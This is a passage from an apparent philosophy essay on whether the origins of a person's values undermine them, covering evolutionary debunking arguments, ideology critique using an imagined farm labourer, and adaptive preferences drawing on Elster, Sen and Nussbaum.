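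The problem is that R takes only a set of values and returns a set of values, so a person's past can affect the result only through what she thinks of it when she finds out. A constructivist who wants to discount a value because of its history, whether or not she minds that history, would need a procedure with a second input, R(v, h), where h is the way she came to hold v. He would also have to explain, from her own practical standpoint, why h should matter if she doesn't care about it.

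## When the origin of a value counts against it

Marta may not care that her employer chose whom she met, but many people would still hold it against her new values. However, explaining where an opinion came from doesn't usually refute it. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the example of Karl Marx, who may have had an agonising skin disease that reportedly causes self-loathing. Some people have suggested that the disease led to his theory of alienation. Even if it did, anyone who wants to reject the theory has to find something wrong with Marx's reasons for it. Rejecting it merely because of its cause is the genetic fallacy.

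### What a debunking argument needs

Origins do sometimes matter, though. Suppose you are sure that the old bridge in your town dates from 1840. A friend then proves to you that she slipped a pill into your coffee last week, and that the pill makes people believe exactly this. She picked it blindfold from a box of pills for different dates. You can't reasonably go on being sure. Kahane sets out the general form of such arguments, which here gives:

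1. Causal premise: the pill explains why you believe that the bridge dates from 1840.
2. Epistemic premise: the pill doesn't track the truth about the bridge. It would have given you the same belief if the bridge dated from 1790.
3. Therefore, you are not justified in believing that the bridge dates from 1840.

The bridge may still date from 1840. The argument removes your grounds for thinking so but gives you none for any other date. If your neighbour swallowed the 1790 pill, neither of you knows how old the bridge is until one of you checks the town records.

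The causal premise is not met if a cause merely leads someone to good evidence. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this casts no doubt on his belief in relativity. Similarly, if the pill had only made you curious about bridges and you had then checked the records, you would know the date. But if it had also made you read every smudged figure in them as 1840, your research would give you no reason to believe that date.

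Values can't be checked against anything like town records. People can defend one value by appealing to another, but eventually they reach something that just seems right to them, and a debunking argument can leave that without any support. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, suggests that we may think as we do about abortion and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. But it is hard to know where to stop debunking, since, as Kahane notes, Nietzsche would have called Singer's utilitarianism a leftover of Christianity too.

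### The Darwinian dilemma

Natural selection has influenced everybody's values, including Nietzsche's. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, asks us to imagine that we had evolved more like lions. Men would often have felt called upon to kill children who weren't their own, and the mothers wouldn't have held it against them. Our considered morality would presumably have been different too. Street claims that selection shaped simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its young, and that these tendencies influenced what people judged once they could talk and reflect. She doesn't think that people inherit moral principles themselves.

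Her argument against realism runs:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what human beings value.
2. Realists must say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent truths about value that they believe in.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our values are probably mistaken, barring an extraordinary coincidence.
4. If it had something to do with them, our ancestors must have left more descendants because they could recognise truths about value.
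5. But this is a poor scientific explanation, because a simpler one accounts for the evidence better.
6. Realists must therefore accept that we are probably wrong about most of what matters, or give up realism.

Street compares values that evolved without regard to truth with a boat that sets out for Bermuda but goes wherever the wind and tides take it. It might arrive, but only by luck. A realist will reply that people can steer by reflecting. Street answers that people can test their values only against one another, so if nearly all the values they started with were off course, they have been sorting "contaminated materials with contaminated tools". Marta had the same problem when she checked each of her answers against the other two.

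The simpler explanation is that parents who felt they ought to feed their children usually did, and so had more descendants, whether or not the feeling was correct. Street thinks this kind of explanation also covers tendencies that many people now reject, such as giving less help to members of other groups. It would be odd to say that people evolved this tendency because outsiders really do deserve less. The same kind of explanation accounts for why nobody treats the fact that something is purple as a reason to scream at it, since screaming at purple things never helped anyone survive.

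Street concludes that value depends on our attitudes. On her view, nothing was valuable before there was life, and creatures began to value things because those that did tended to survive. Breaking a leg is bad because we evolved to regard it as bad and that judgement withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of our other values. It is then no coincidence that evolution led us to value things that are valuable, and explaining the match requires no special faculty. She adds that any influence on our values, not only evolution, would raise the same dilemma if it was extensive enough and scientists could explain its effects without mentioning independent truths about value.

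### Whether evolution can settle the question

Some realists think evolution doesn't fully explain our moral beliefs. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that people may hold some moral beliefs partly because they recognise moral facts, much as competent mathematicians recognise mathematical ones. Davies (2015) explains that Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer propose one such belief, that everyone's good matters equally. They accept that evolution explains most moral beliefs, but not this one, since a creature who lived by it would give its own children no special help. They think people reach it by reason, a general ability that was useful to our ancestors for other purposes and that also lets us prove theorems with no practical use.

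It isn't clear that this belief escapes. Davies observes that, from the point of view of the universe, everyone's good would also matter equally if nobody's mattered at all. Kahane imagines a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. A critic tells him that his garden is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting it impartially is pointless too. Similarly, if evolution gave us an unfounded concern for our relatives, extending that concern to strangers doesn't make it any better founded.

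Berker offers realists a better reply, which accepts that evolution has influenced all our values. Suppose you tell me this evening that you will stay at home tomorrow. I believe you, and you do stay at home. My belief didn't keep you there, and your staying there didn't cause my belief, but your intention explains both. Realists can say something similar about feeding children. Feeding children keeps them alive, so ancestors who thought they ought to feed their children had more descendants. According to the realist, the same fact makes it true that parents ought to feed their children. Evolution could then have led people to a moral truth even though none of their ancestors could detect one.

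The reply relies on distinguishing causation from dependence. Biologists can discover why people came to think they should feed their children. This kind of research can't settle whether parents should do so because it keeps the children alive or because parents value it, since neither answer is a claim about causes. The evolutionary facts are therefore compatible with both realism and constructivism.

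Street objects that this reply assumes a moral truth in order to show that we are good at finding moral truths. The objection is fair, but Berker argues that it also applies to her. To explain how our values can be mostly right, she assumes that people's reasons depend on what they value, and she reached that view with a mind shaped by evolution. Street answers that even an alien with completely different values could reach the same view, so it doesn't rest on any particular values of ours. Berker isn't persuaded, because Street's theory needs substantive assumptions about which of a person's conflicting values should take priority. He also points out that the alien needn't have evolved, and that if it could still use a version of her argument, evolution was never essential to the argument.

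Vavova argues in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* that people can't judge whether a process leads to true moral beliefs without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. A debunker who forbids realists to use any moral beliefs sets a standard that nobody could meet on other subjects either. People can check one sense against another, but they can't check all their senses at once without relying on any of them. If that were a reason to give up every moral belief, it would be just as good a reason to stop believing in tables, and evolution would play no part in the argument. Skarsaune (2011) argues in *Darwin and moral realism* that the dilemma gives realists nothing new to worry about. If a moral claim is true, a realist can say that evolution pushed us towards the truth, and if it is false, that evolution pushed us away from it.

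None of this shows that our values are right. Berker compares us to someone who finds a history book of unknown origin and reads, halfway through, how carefully its makers destroyed all the inaccurate books. That chapter is no reason to trust the rest. But realists and constructivists are both in this position, so the evolutionary story gives little support to either against the other. More modest debunking, aimed at particular instincts, is still possible. A realist who is confident that outsiders matter as much as neighbours can use that belief to conclude that our instincts about outsiders have misled us.

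### A truth for the process to miss

A process can fail to track the truth only if there is a truth to track. Suppose another of your friend's pills makes people care about garden birds. She secretly gives you one in the autumn, and by January you are putting out seed every morning. You like being someone who does this, and nothing else you value counts against it. Then she tells you about the pill. If you are a realist, you should wonder whether garden birds deserve so much trouble, because the pill would have made you care about them even if they didn't. But if you are a constructivist like Street, you can keep putting out seed, because your concern for the birds survives scrutiny and, on your view, there is no further truth about whether to care for them that the pill could have failed to track.

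Street states that evaluative truth depends on the attitudes people have, "however we originally came to have them". Vavova, who disputes her argument, agrees that antirealists "needn't worry from where those values came".

According to Kahane, philosophers who debunk particular moral beliefs tend to overlook that their arguments assume independent moral facts. Most people think it is worse to push a man in front of a trolley to save five others than to divert the trolley so that it kills him. Joshua Greene explains this as an evolved horror of violence at close quarters, and he and Singer conclude that we shouldn't trust that reaction. An opponent who doesn't believe in independent moral facts has no reason to accept this argument. If she later came to believe in them, she might have to change her mind about the trolley too. Kahane finds it odd that a view about the nature of value should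 make so much difference to which particular values a person can justifiably hold, but this follows from how debunking arguments work.

Tropman's *Evolutionary debunking arguments* (2014) lists immunity to debunking among the supposed advantages of constructivism. Street recommends her view because it lets us keep our values after we learn that a process indifferent to moral truth produced them. But this immunity is a problem for anyone who objects to propaganda. If natural selection doesn't discredit a father's love for his children, it is hard to see how the government's secretly funded novels about devoted daughters could discredit a daughter's devotion to him merely by causing it.

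A constructivist might reply that selection gave humans their first values, whereas the government interfered with women who already had values. This is a real difference, but Street doesn't use it. She counts selection as only one of "all kinds of other causes" whose results we test against one another. She can't use debunking arguments to settle whether it matters in itself that somebody implanted a value.

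### What a constructivist can still object to

Constructivists accept many truths that a process could miss, including all ordinary facts. Suppose a company selling infant formula spends years telling women that a working mother's milk is too thin to nourish a baby, and many come to believe that a good mother uses a bottle. The belief about milk is as easy to debunk as the belief about the bridge, because the company would have said the same thing whatever the milk was like. A woman who values the bottle only for her baby's health has no reason to prefer it and never had one. But another woman may now have a different reason to prefer it, because her husband can do the night feeds. Her preference came from the same lie but no longer depends on it, so a constructivist can't count the lie against her preference.

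A process that shapes people's values may also damage their ability to scrutinize those values. A sect might wake its recruits at four, keep them working until midnight and never leave them alone. One recruit believes that she must always obey the leader and that she must never abandon her children. The leader has told her to send them away. She is too tired to notice the conflict, and says that she has thought it over and is at peace. A constructivist can discount what she says without believing in independent moral facts. Her reasons don't depend on whether she is able to scrutinize her values, so she still has the reasons that the sect has kept her from seeing.

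It is harder to say what is wrong if the sect lets her sleep but teaches her that every doubt is a temptation. She can follow an argument to the end, but she then disregards it on principle. Street would have to test this principle, like any other value, against the woman's other values, and it will pass if the sect has brought them into line. A constructivist who wants to call this damage must show that good reflection requires openness to criticism, even for someone who sees no value in openness.

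Origins also matter before anyone has finished reflecting. On Street's view, a value that a person holds now may not survive scrutiny, and the process that produced it can fail to track whether it would. If you had taken the bird pill only an hour ago, you would not know whether your new concern for birds fitted with everything else you care about, such as your cat. The pill would be a good reason to wait before buying birdseed. Since real people never finish reflecting, a constructivist can have this kind of doubt about almost any value with a suspicious history, unless we stipulate that the value would survive.

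The immunity also does not cover beliefs about other people's reasons. Berker points out that if a person's reasons depend on that person's own values, my judgements about your reasons concern something independent of me. Suppose the government's novels have convinced the daughter that her father has every reason to refuse a nursing home. The government would have paid for the same novels even if most old people preferred professional nurses, so she should ask her father instead of relying on the novels.

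But if the novels have influenced her father too, she may be right about him. Berker considers a reply like this on Street's behalf, that evolution gave people similar values and so made them right about one another's reasons. He objects that people disagree too much for this to be true, and that it wouldn't make us right about anyone whose history differs from ours. A campaign that won over a whole country would remove the disagreement there, so its citizens would be right about one another's reasons. But they could still be wrong about what old people abroad have reason to want.

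## Ideology critique: acceptance produced by the power it supports

Natural selection gains nothing from a father's love for his children, whereas the government that paid for novels about devoted daughters saved money on nursing homes. Debunking arguments ignore this difference, because they concern only whether the process that produced a belief tracks the truth. Critics of ideology think it matters a great deal who gains. In their sense of the word, an ideology is a set of beliefs and values that help to sustain one group's domination of another, and that people accept partly because of that domination. (The word began more innocently. According to Eagleton (1994), in *Ideology*, the French aristocrat Destutt de Tracy coined it in a prison cell during the Terror as a name for the science of ideas, and Napoleon turned it into an insult.)

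Roberts (2024), in *Ideology and Self-Emancipation*, traces the theory to arguments like one the English radical William Benbow made in 1832. Benbow wondered why working people put up with their condition when they had the strength to end it. His answer was "want of knowledge of their own worth and power". He thought superstition and prejudice kept them submissive, and that the ruling classes encouraged both.

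Amos, an imaginary farm labourer of Benbow's time, believes that the squire ought to govern the parish and that labourers ought to obey him, because God has given every man his station. He learned this from a parson the squire chose and at a school the squire pays for.

### Three things that can be wrong with a belief

The philosopher Raymond Geuss wrote a study of the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who drew on Marx and Freud. In a chapter that Eagleton reprints, he distinguishes three grounds for calling an outlook ideological: its content, its function and its origin.

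Amos's belief about stations is open to criticism on all three grounds. Its content is mistaken if he thinks ranks are part of nature, like the seasons, because people created them and could abolish them. (Geuss lists other mistakes of this kind, such as mistaking one group's interest for everybody's.) Its function is to keep the squire in power. Its origin is suspect because the squire controls the people who taught it to Amos.

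But a belief can have one of these faults without the others, as some of Amos's other beliefs show:

- He thinks a witch dried up his cow. This is false, but it does nothing for the squire.
- He thinks that rebellion is hopeless. The courts hanged some of the labourers who rioted in 1830 and transported hundreds more, so he has good evidence for this. It probably protects the squire better than any sermon, though, as Geuss says of such beliefs, it doesn't justify the squire's power.
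- He thinks that heavy drinking ruins families. The parson preached this because the farmers wanted sober men at harvest. It is true all the same, and sober labourers are better at organising against farmers.

According to *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013), a summary of Geuss's book, the Frankfurt theorists criticised ideologies as delusions, not merely as immoral. They therefore had to explain why a bad function or origin should make a belief a delusion.

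A belief's function doesn't seem enough by itself to discredit the belief. Every society frustrates some of its members' wishes, so a belief isn't defective just because it supports somebody's power to do so. Geuss considers narrowing the charge, for example to beliefs that support unequal power, or power more unequal than the society needs to maintain itself. But he asks why even this surplus inequality should always be illegitimate. Anyone who criticises a belief for supporting someone's power must already have some view about which power is wrong, and a constructivist would then have to show that this view survives reflection too. Criticising a belief's origin is attractive because it seems to require no such view in advance.

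### Two tests of origin

Geuss bases his test on the Frankfurt School's comparison between social theory and psychoanalysis. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Find out why a person really holds a belief or value, including any motives she doesn't admit to.
2. Suppose that she comes to recognise and acknowledge this.
3. Ask whether she would still see any reason to hold it. If she wouldn't, it is ideological.

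An unflattering motive isn't enough to discredit what it leads someone to accept. In one of Geuss's examples, vanity leads a person to make a habit of acting virtuously. If he faces up to his vanity, he may lose some of his enthusiasm for the habit, but he can still see that it is good.

Suppose that Amos believes in stations partly on the parson's word and partly because the belief is a comfort. The squire turned Amos's sister out of her cottage, and Amos finds it less humiliating to take off his hat to such a man if God requires it. If nothing else supports the belief, he will see no reason to keep it once he admits to himself why he holds it. He will still think that drink ruins families, because he has watched it ruin his brother's, and he will still be afraid of the soldiers. So the test picks out only his belief about stations. Geuss wonders how often people hold a belief solely for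 reasons they couldn't acknowledge. The test is close to Korsgaard's condition that a moral commitment must survive our learning its true explanation, but Geuss applies it to outlooks that help to oppress people.

Bernard Williams's test concerns what people's acceptance can justify. In the political essays collected after his death, Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, calls it the critical theory principle. As a procedure it would be:

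1. Identify a group with power over another, and the story that is meant to justify this power.
2. Find out whether the weaker group accepts the story because of that same power.
3. If so, don't count their acceptance as a justification.

Suppose a magistrate tells Benbow that the labourers think the ranks are just. Benbow can reply that the squire chose the parson and pays for the school, so the labourers' opinion is evidence of the squire's power and not of his right to it. This reply doesn't depend on whether Amos would change his mind if he knew this. It also doesn't show that the squire has no right to govern, since he might have some other justification.

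The principle follows from Williams's axiom that power doesn't justify itself. He adds that the powerful need a justification when they claim authority. The Spartans treated the Helots, whom they had enslaved, as enemies, and at one period each new group of officials declared war on them again. They didn't claim that the Helots had a duty to obey. The squire, by contrast, tells Amos that it would be wrong to resist him, so he owes Amos a reason.

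*Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams's last book, brings the two tests together. Williams had come to think that the bare principle was too crude, because people acquire many perfectly good beliefs through somebody else's power. He therefore asks whether members of the weaker group would give up their belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it, and he describes the steps by which they might do so. In Amos's case they would be:

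1. The ranks in this parish are basically just.
2. We believe this only because the parson and the schoolmaster taught us to.
3. They have the authority to teach it only if the ranks are just, since they owe their own positions to those ranks.
4. They would have taught it, and probably believed it, whether or not it was true.

A labourer who gets this far has no reason left to believe them. Williams thinks he will go further than doubting them and conclude that the arrangement was unjust even while he accepted it. Everyone always knew that the squire was better off, and without the story about stations nothing justifies the arrangement, so it looks like plain force.

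### All upbringing involves power

Parents have enormous power over small children, and they often use it to teach them that children should look after their parents in old age, which is in the parents' interest. If power and interest are enough to discredit a belief, then a daughter who nurses her father because she was taught this is a victim of ideology, whether or not the government's novels also influenced her.

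Williams accepts the general point and says that good teaching is often a benign kind of seduction. But he thinks a geography lesson differs from Amos's schooling in two ways. Teachers have no obvious motive for teaching that Paris is in France unless it is, and they teach their pupils about maps, so the pupils can check.

Moral education is rarely so easy to check, though the daughter seems at first to be in a better position than Amos. She can see that her father is frightened at night, which gives her a reason to help him that doesn't depend on his having brought her up to do so. Amos could look for a similar reason, perhaps that the squire settles quarrels fairly and gives away coal in bad winters. But if Amos's idea of fairness also came from the parson, it is hard to say whether he has found an independent reason or the same one again. Williams admits that the difficulty with his principle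 is deciding what counts as "produced by" coercive power. He thinks some cases are easy, including those where people accept a racial or sexual hierarchy that harms them, because the arguments for those hierarchies are false or irrelevant.

He judges a society less harshly when its rulers and ruled share a belief that nobody can plausibly see as a way to keep the rulers in power. He would reject the belief but might not call the society unjust, because its members are "jointly caught up" in the same picture of the world. The islanders who live by the Mafioso's code may be in this position, if no group among them gains much from the code.

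### People who learn the origin and don't mind

Amos might follow all four steps and remain unconvinced. He might say that God often works through squires and parsons, and that he would expect Him to have labourers hear the truth from their betters. The result of the longer test depends on which beliefs people keep while they take it. Williams recognizes that if they keep everything they now believe, almost any belief will pass, and that if they replace it all with an outsider's beliefs, the test achieves nothing the outsider couldn't have achieved without it. His steps are a compromise that starts from what Amos believes and lets each thought unsettle the next, but they may not change his mind.

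Amia Srinivasan's account of justification avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on what people would think if they reflected. In *Radical Externalism*, she considers people who form beliefs under "bad ideology", where widespread false beliefs and oppression sustain each other. One of them, Radha, is beaten by her husband and believes, like everyone around her, that she deserves it. Another, Nour, can tell that her host at supper is a racist but may not know how she can tell. *Radical Internalism* (2020), a reply to Srinivasan, reports her as holding that Nour's belief is justified because it is reliably connected to the truth, and that Radha's is unjustified because it isn't. More reflection among the same neighbours wouldn't make Radha's belief justified.

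Srinivasan's verdict on Radha is very appealing, but a Humean constructivist can't simply borrow it. It relies on there being a truth about what Radha deserves that her community has missed. A Kantian can say that there is one, if Korsgaard's argument about humanity works. Street would have to find something in Radha's own outlook that counts against her belief, such as horror at the thought of anyone treating her daughter this way, and there might be nothing. Nour's case is easier. Whether her host is a racist depends on his attitudes and not on hers, so a constructivist can agree that she has detected a fact. (Pettigrew (2021), in *Radical epistemology, structural explanations, and epistemic weaponry*, disputes Srinivasan's further argument that this account of justification is the better one for political purposes.)

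In *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking* (2019), Srinivasan also doubts that exposing the origins of people's ideas is a promising way to show the ideas are unjustified. The title points to another use for such histories: making people notice what their ideas do in the world and ask whether they want to keep using them. Amos could ask how his talk of stations affects his children. A constructivist can accept that question because it is practical, but Amos will answer it with the values he has.

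### The critic's own position

Benbow had also grown up in England and had interests of his own, so if the parson's position explains his beliefs, Benbow's may explain his too. Radhakrishnan's thesis, *What's False about False Consciousness*, lists authoritarianism among the usual complaints against critics who tell the oppressed that they are deluded.

Eagleton and Ng (2025) both answer that a critic of ideology belongs to the society she criticises and doesn't need to stand outside it. Eagleton says she can work from the contradictions within a culture. Benbow could point out, for instance, that the parson also preaches that all souls are equal before God. This is good advice in a parish with such contradictions, but the islanders' code has none, or none that they can see.

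Rosen points out in *On Voluntary Servitude and the Theory of Ideology* that everyone sometimes decides they used to think or feel the wrong thing, without claiming a privileged view of reality. A critic who makes the same judgement about somebody else has to justify it, but isn't doing anything peculiar. This answers the objection that nobody could ever be in a position to criticise an ideology. But it doesn't help a Humean, who has to justify the judgement to Amos from Amos's own standpoint.

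Sally Haslanger, a philosopher who writes on race and gender, also discusses consciousness-raising, in which people who share a situation compare their experiences and begin to see their private troubles as caused by a social arrangement. If Amos and his neighbours did this, their criticism would start from their own complaints, so the charge of authoritarianism would be much weaker. They could still be wrong about what caused their troubles, so their conclusions would need testing like anybody else's.

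### How would an ideology keep itself going?

Rosen is far more worried about explanation. He defines ideology as false consciousness that exists because it helps to preserve a social order. Biologists can say that giraffes have long necks because long necks help them reach leaves, since they know how breeding and selection bring this about. Rosen thinks that nobody has described a comparable process by which societies produce the beliefs that would preserve them, and that there is no good evidence that they generally do produce such beliefs. Marxists often reason that if a society is oppressive and its members accept it, the society must have deluded them. Rosen objects that this conclusion needs a great deal more evidence.

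Rosen argues that rulers' control of schools and newspapers doesn't explain why people who are disadvantaged by the rulers' ideas would believe them. Marxists hold that people's ideas generally follow their interests, and it is odd to suspend this rule for everyone except the rulers.

He offers another explanation of obedience. A lone gunman can hold a roomful of hostages who could easily overpower him together, because none of them can be sure that the others will move. The labourers may have been in the same situation after 1830. If so, Amos may never have believed in stations. He may have nodded at the parson because he didn't know who would stand beside him if he stopped. This would answer Benbow's puzzle without assuming that the labourers were deluded, and there would be no acceptance to which either test could apply.

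Haslanger supplies part of what Rosen asks for. She adopts the French Marxist Louis Althusser's distinction between institutions that work mainly by force, such as the army and prisons, and those that work mainly by ideology, such as churches, schools, families and the press. Amos could have learned to accept his position in institutions of the second kind. Rosen rightly objects that Althusser assumes these institutions sustain the social order and asks only how they do it. Schools don't reliably teach obedience. The schoolmaster who taught Amos to know his place may also have taught him to read, which would have enabled him to read Benbow.

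Rosen's objection barely weakens the two tests, because neither depends on the idea that societies maintain themselves as organisms do. The tests require evidence about how particular people came to accept a particular arrangement. Such evidence may be plentiful when a government pays for novels, and very scarce when a belief has spread over two centuries without anyone planning it. Williams warns that showing who benefits isn't enough.

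### Can a constructivist use the tests?

A Humean can adopt Geuss's test almost unchanged, but it adds little to the scrutiny Street already requires. That scrutiny takes account of all the ordinary facts, including how Amos came by his belief. If he defers to the squire only because he trusts the parson to know what God wants, and the parson is in no position to know, his deference fails scrutiny. But if Amos has come to love the old order for itself, with its harvest suppers and everyone knowing who he is, he can learn where that love came from and go on loving it.

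Williams's original principle discounts Amos's acceptance even then. It therefore makes a person's history matter whether or not he cares about it, and the constructivist needs a reason for that. One reason is that power can't be its own justification. If the squire's power produces Amos's acceptance, and that acceptance is what makes the power right, then the justification is circular, and a person can see this without valuing freedom.

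The circle is more of a problem for constructivists than for Amos. Amos thinks the squire ought to govern because God ordained it, and would say so even if every labourer in England disagreed. Constructivists hold that values are correct because they survive reflection, so they must worry about a squire who can influence which values survive.

Street could answer that Amos's values may give him conclusive reason to take off his hat, wherever those values came from, but that his attachment to the old order needn't settle whether the squire has a right to demand it. This is probably the best reply open to a Humean, but it concedes that Amos isn't mistaken about what he has reason to do. The most a critic can then say is that the squire may not defend himself by citing Amos's acceptance.

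Williams also thinks that his method extends to moral beliefs that aren't about who should rule, and that people have an interest in not being in another person's power, especially when they don't recognise that power. This is a value of freedom, and a Humean can appeal to it only with people who share it. Most people do, which is why they are angry when they find out that somebody has been managing them, but Amos might not. Rawls could supply the value from his ideal of citizens as free and equal, which he doesn't claim to construct. O'Neill could say that a squire wrongs labourers if he relies on their not noticing what he is doing, but, as with the government's novels, this wouldn't make Amos's love of harvest suppers a mistake.

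Jürgen Habermas, a later member of the Frankfurt School, built freedom into reflection from the start by proposing that sound beliefs are those people could agree on in a discussion free from domination. Williams objects that persuasion is itself a kind of power, and that nobody can say in general terms, before the discussion begins, which kinds are improper. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, finds a related tension in Williams's own position. Williams wanted to draw political standards from political life itself rather than from a moral theory, but Aytac argues that the critical theory principle doesn't fit this aim because it is a standard for judging how people form beliefs.

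Both tests also work best when there is someone like the squire to point to. Suppose Amos has never wanted to own land. No sermon told him not to want it, and the squire has never thought about it. But no labourer he knows has ever owned a field, and as a boy he stopped seeing fields as something he might own.

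## Adaptive preferences: wants shaped by narrow options

Suppose Parliament decides to divide up a parish's common land and sends a commissioner to find out who wants it. The squire wants all of it. Amos, a labourer, says he wouldn't know what to do with a field. If the commissioner gives the squire all the land, both men get what they want. But Amos is indifferent to land because labourers never get any, so it would be odd to cite his indifference as a reason for giving him none.

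In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people form in response to narrowed options, usually without noticing.

### The fox and the grapes

In the fable behind the title of Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Richard Holton points out in a preface to the book that this illustration isn't quite right, because the grapes aren't sour and the fox is mistaken. If the fox had instead stopped wanting grapes, he would have no false belief to correct. That case is harder for constructivists, who can discount a value that depends on a factual error.

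Now suppose that Lena wants to be a surgeon, in a country where no hospital trains women. After a few years she no longer wants to. She has come to think of surgeons as butchers with good manners, and it would surprise her to hear that the hospitals' rule had anything to do with this. Hers is an adaptive preference. Elster distinguishes this process from several others, which in Lena's case might have gone like this:

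- She knows that the rule won't change in her lifetime and decides not to spend her life regretting it. She takes up midwifery and trains herself to care about it. Elster calls this character planning, and he has no objection to it.
- She watches some operations and finds that she can't stand the sight of blood. She has learned something about surgery, and would have lost interest even if every hospital had been begging women to apply.
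- She still wants to be a surgeon but is afraid of settling for a comfortable marriage, so she spends her savings on a one-way passage to a country that does train women. This is precommitment. Like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast, she changes her options and leaves her wants alone.

It can be hard to tell which of these has happened. Mongin (1991), discussing Elster's work, mentions a farmer who tries the city and then returns to farming. He may have learned that country life suits him, or he may just be used to it. The processes can also mix. A soldier who asks to go to the front cuts off his own retreat, as Ulysses did, and may then lose his fear of danger, as the fox lost his taste for grapes. Elster suggested that people who adapt without noticing tend to devalue unavailable options more than they need to, while people who deliberately shape their characters adjust only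 as far as they must. Mongin remarks that Elster offered no test of this, and that mixed cases like the soldier's would make testing harder.

### Contentment as a measure of how people fare

In the chapter *Sour grapes*, Elster challenges utilitarianism by asking why the satisfaction of people's wants should be the criterion of justice if the available options have already shaped those wants. Holton separates two difficulties. The first is that if people adapted completely, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help anyone choose between policies. The second is that the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he managed without them.

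Elster's historical example is the Industrial Revolution. A family of weavers might be content in their village, while their grandchildren are discontented in a mill town because they can picture a fairer industrial society. Elster thinks this change in wants was a gain in autonomy, since the grandchildren want something beyond what they can get, even if comparing the two generations' satisfaction suggests that industry made life worse. Mongin objects that Elster's comparison requires villagers who have never seen a factory to have a view about factory life. He adds that the example seems to break another of Elster's conditions for autonomy, which doesn't allow people to reverse their ranking of the two ways of life.

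Constructivists don't have to measure well-being by satisfaction. But narrow options may also have limited the values people start with when they reflect, and Humean constructivists have only those values to work from.

### The widows of Singur

The economist Amartya Sen is largely responsible for making adaptive preferences a concern in the study of poverty. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, Sen (1987) argues that people who have long been deprived learn to enjoy small mercies and to want only what they are likely to get. This protects them from disappointment, but measures of happiness or fulfilled desire then hardly register their deprivation. Sen prefers to judge how people are doing by what they are able to do or be, such as whether they can read, stay well nourished or appear in public without shame.

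Sen's best-known evidence comes from a health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine (Lal and Seal, 1949, *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*). In the figures he quotes in his other writings, 48.5 per cent of widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of widows did. The contrast is even sharper for "indifferent health" alone, which depends more on a person's own judgement than illness does. No widows reported it, compared with 45.6 per cent of widowers. Sen thought it most unlikely that the widows were healthier, given how badly rural families tended to treat them. He concluded that they had come to expect so little that they didn't think of themselves as unwell.

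The figures make this plausible, but they don't establish it. Showing that the widows underrated their illnesses would require comparing their answers with medical examinations of the same women. Widows and widowers also aren't similar groups. Jensen, in *Caste, Culture, and the Status and Well-Being of Widows in India*, reports that Indian husbands are on average about six years older than their wives, and that widowers remarry more often. If this was also true in 1944, some of the widows may have been fairly young, and the remaining widowers may have included many men who were too ill to remarry.

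Women's answers may also have depended on who was listening. A widow who lived on her brother-in-law's charity might have thought it unwise to complain in front of him, in which case she had adapted her answers rather than her wants. A result of exactly zero also raises the possibility that interviewers didn't ask women the question in the same way. Later surveys don't repeat the pattern. *Morbidity Patterns and Health Care Seeking Behavior among Older Widows in India* (Agrawal and Keshri, 2014) used a 2004 national survey and found illness 13 per cent more common among older widows than among older widowers. These widows did report their illnesses, though they were much less likely to seek treatment.

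Even on Sen's reading, the Singur widows were wrong only about their health, an ordinary fact that any constructivist can take into account. The survey does not show whether they would still accept their place in the household if they knew how ill they were.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum offers more direct evidence, from people whose circumstances changed. She talked to women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh who were severely malnourished and lacked a reliable supply of clean water. By her account, they had felt no anger about this and hadn't thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. They then began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. Her evidence comes from conversations, not a controlled study, and people may misremember how content they used to be. Sen cites similar findings about paid work. Zarina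 Bhatty studied women who made cigarettes in Allahabad and found that most had more say in how their families spent money, and that many thought women should have their own income. But the lacemakers Maria Mies studied in Narsapur worked at home and regarded their work as a spare-time activity, although dealers sold the lace all over the world.

### How a want can keep options narrow

Sen also explains how a person's wants can help to keep her options narrow. Suppose that Joan and her husband have twelve hours of free time a week between them. If they separated, he would have six hours and she would have two, because she would have the children and a worse job. The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for dividing the benefits of cooperation, which is to maximise the product of the two people's gains over what each would have if cooperation broke down. If he gets *h* hours and she gets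 *w*, they maximise

(*h* − 6)(*w* − 2),

which gives him eight hours and her four.

Now suppose that Joan also cares about her husband's leisure, and counts an hour of it as half as good as an hour of her own. Her score at any division is *w* + *h*/2, and her score if they separate is 5, so the rule now maximises

(*h* − 6)(*w* + *h*/2 − 5).

This gives him ten hours of leisure and her two, which is what she would have if she had left him. If he cared about her leisure in the same way, he would be back to eight hours and she to four.

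Sen claims only that, other things being equal, people who give less weight to their own well-being end up with less of it, and that the results carry over into the next round of bargaining. This claim doesn't depend on Nash's exact rule. With two hours a week, Joan is unlikely to train for a better job, so she will be just as badly placed if the marriage fails. Her contentment doesn't show that the division is fair, even though nobody has deceived her and there is nothing wrong with caring about one's husband.

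### What might be wrong with these preferences

Joan lets her husband decide how they spend money and whom they see. She grew up in a town where wives did this and single women could hardly earn a living. She has thought about the arrangement and approves of it.

An account of what is wrong with her preference should also deal sensibly with Tom, who lost the use of his legs in a climbing accident at twenty. He hated his life for a year. He now coaches a wheelchair basketball team, seldom thinks about mountains, and says his life is as good as it ever was. Many disabled people say something similar. In the 1990s Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people, and about 54 per cent of those with moderate to serious disabilities rated their quality of life as good or excellent. People without disabilities often find such ratings hard to believe, and some attribute them to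 adaptation.

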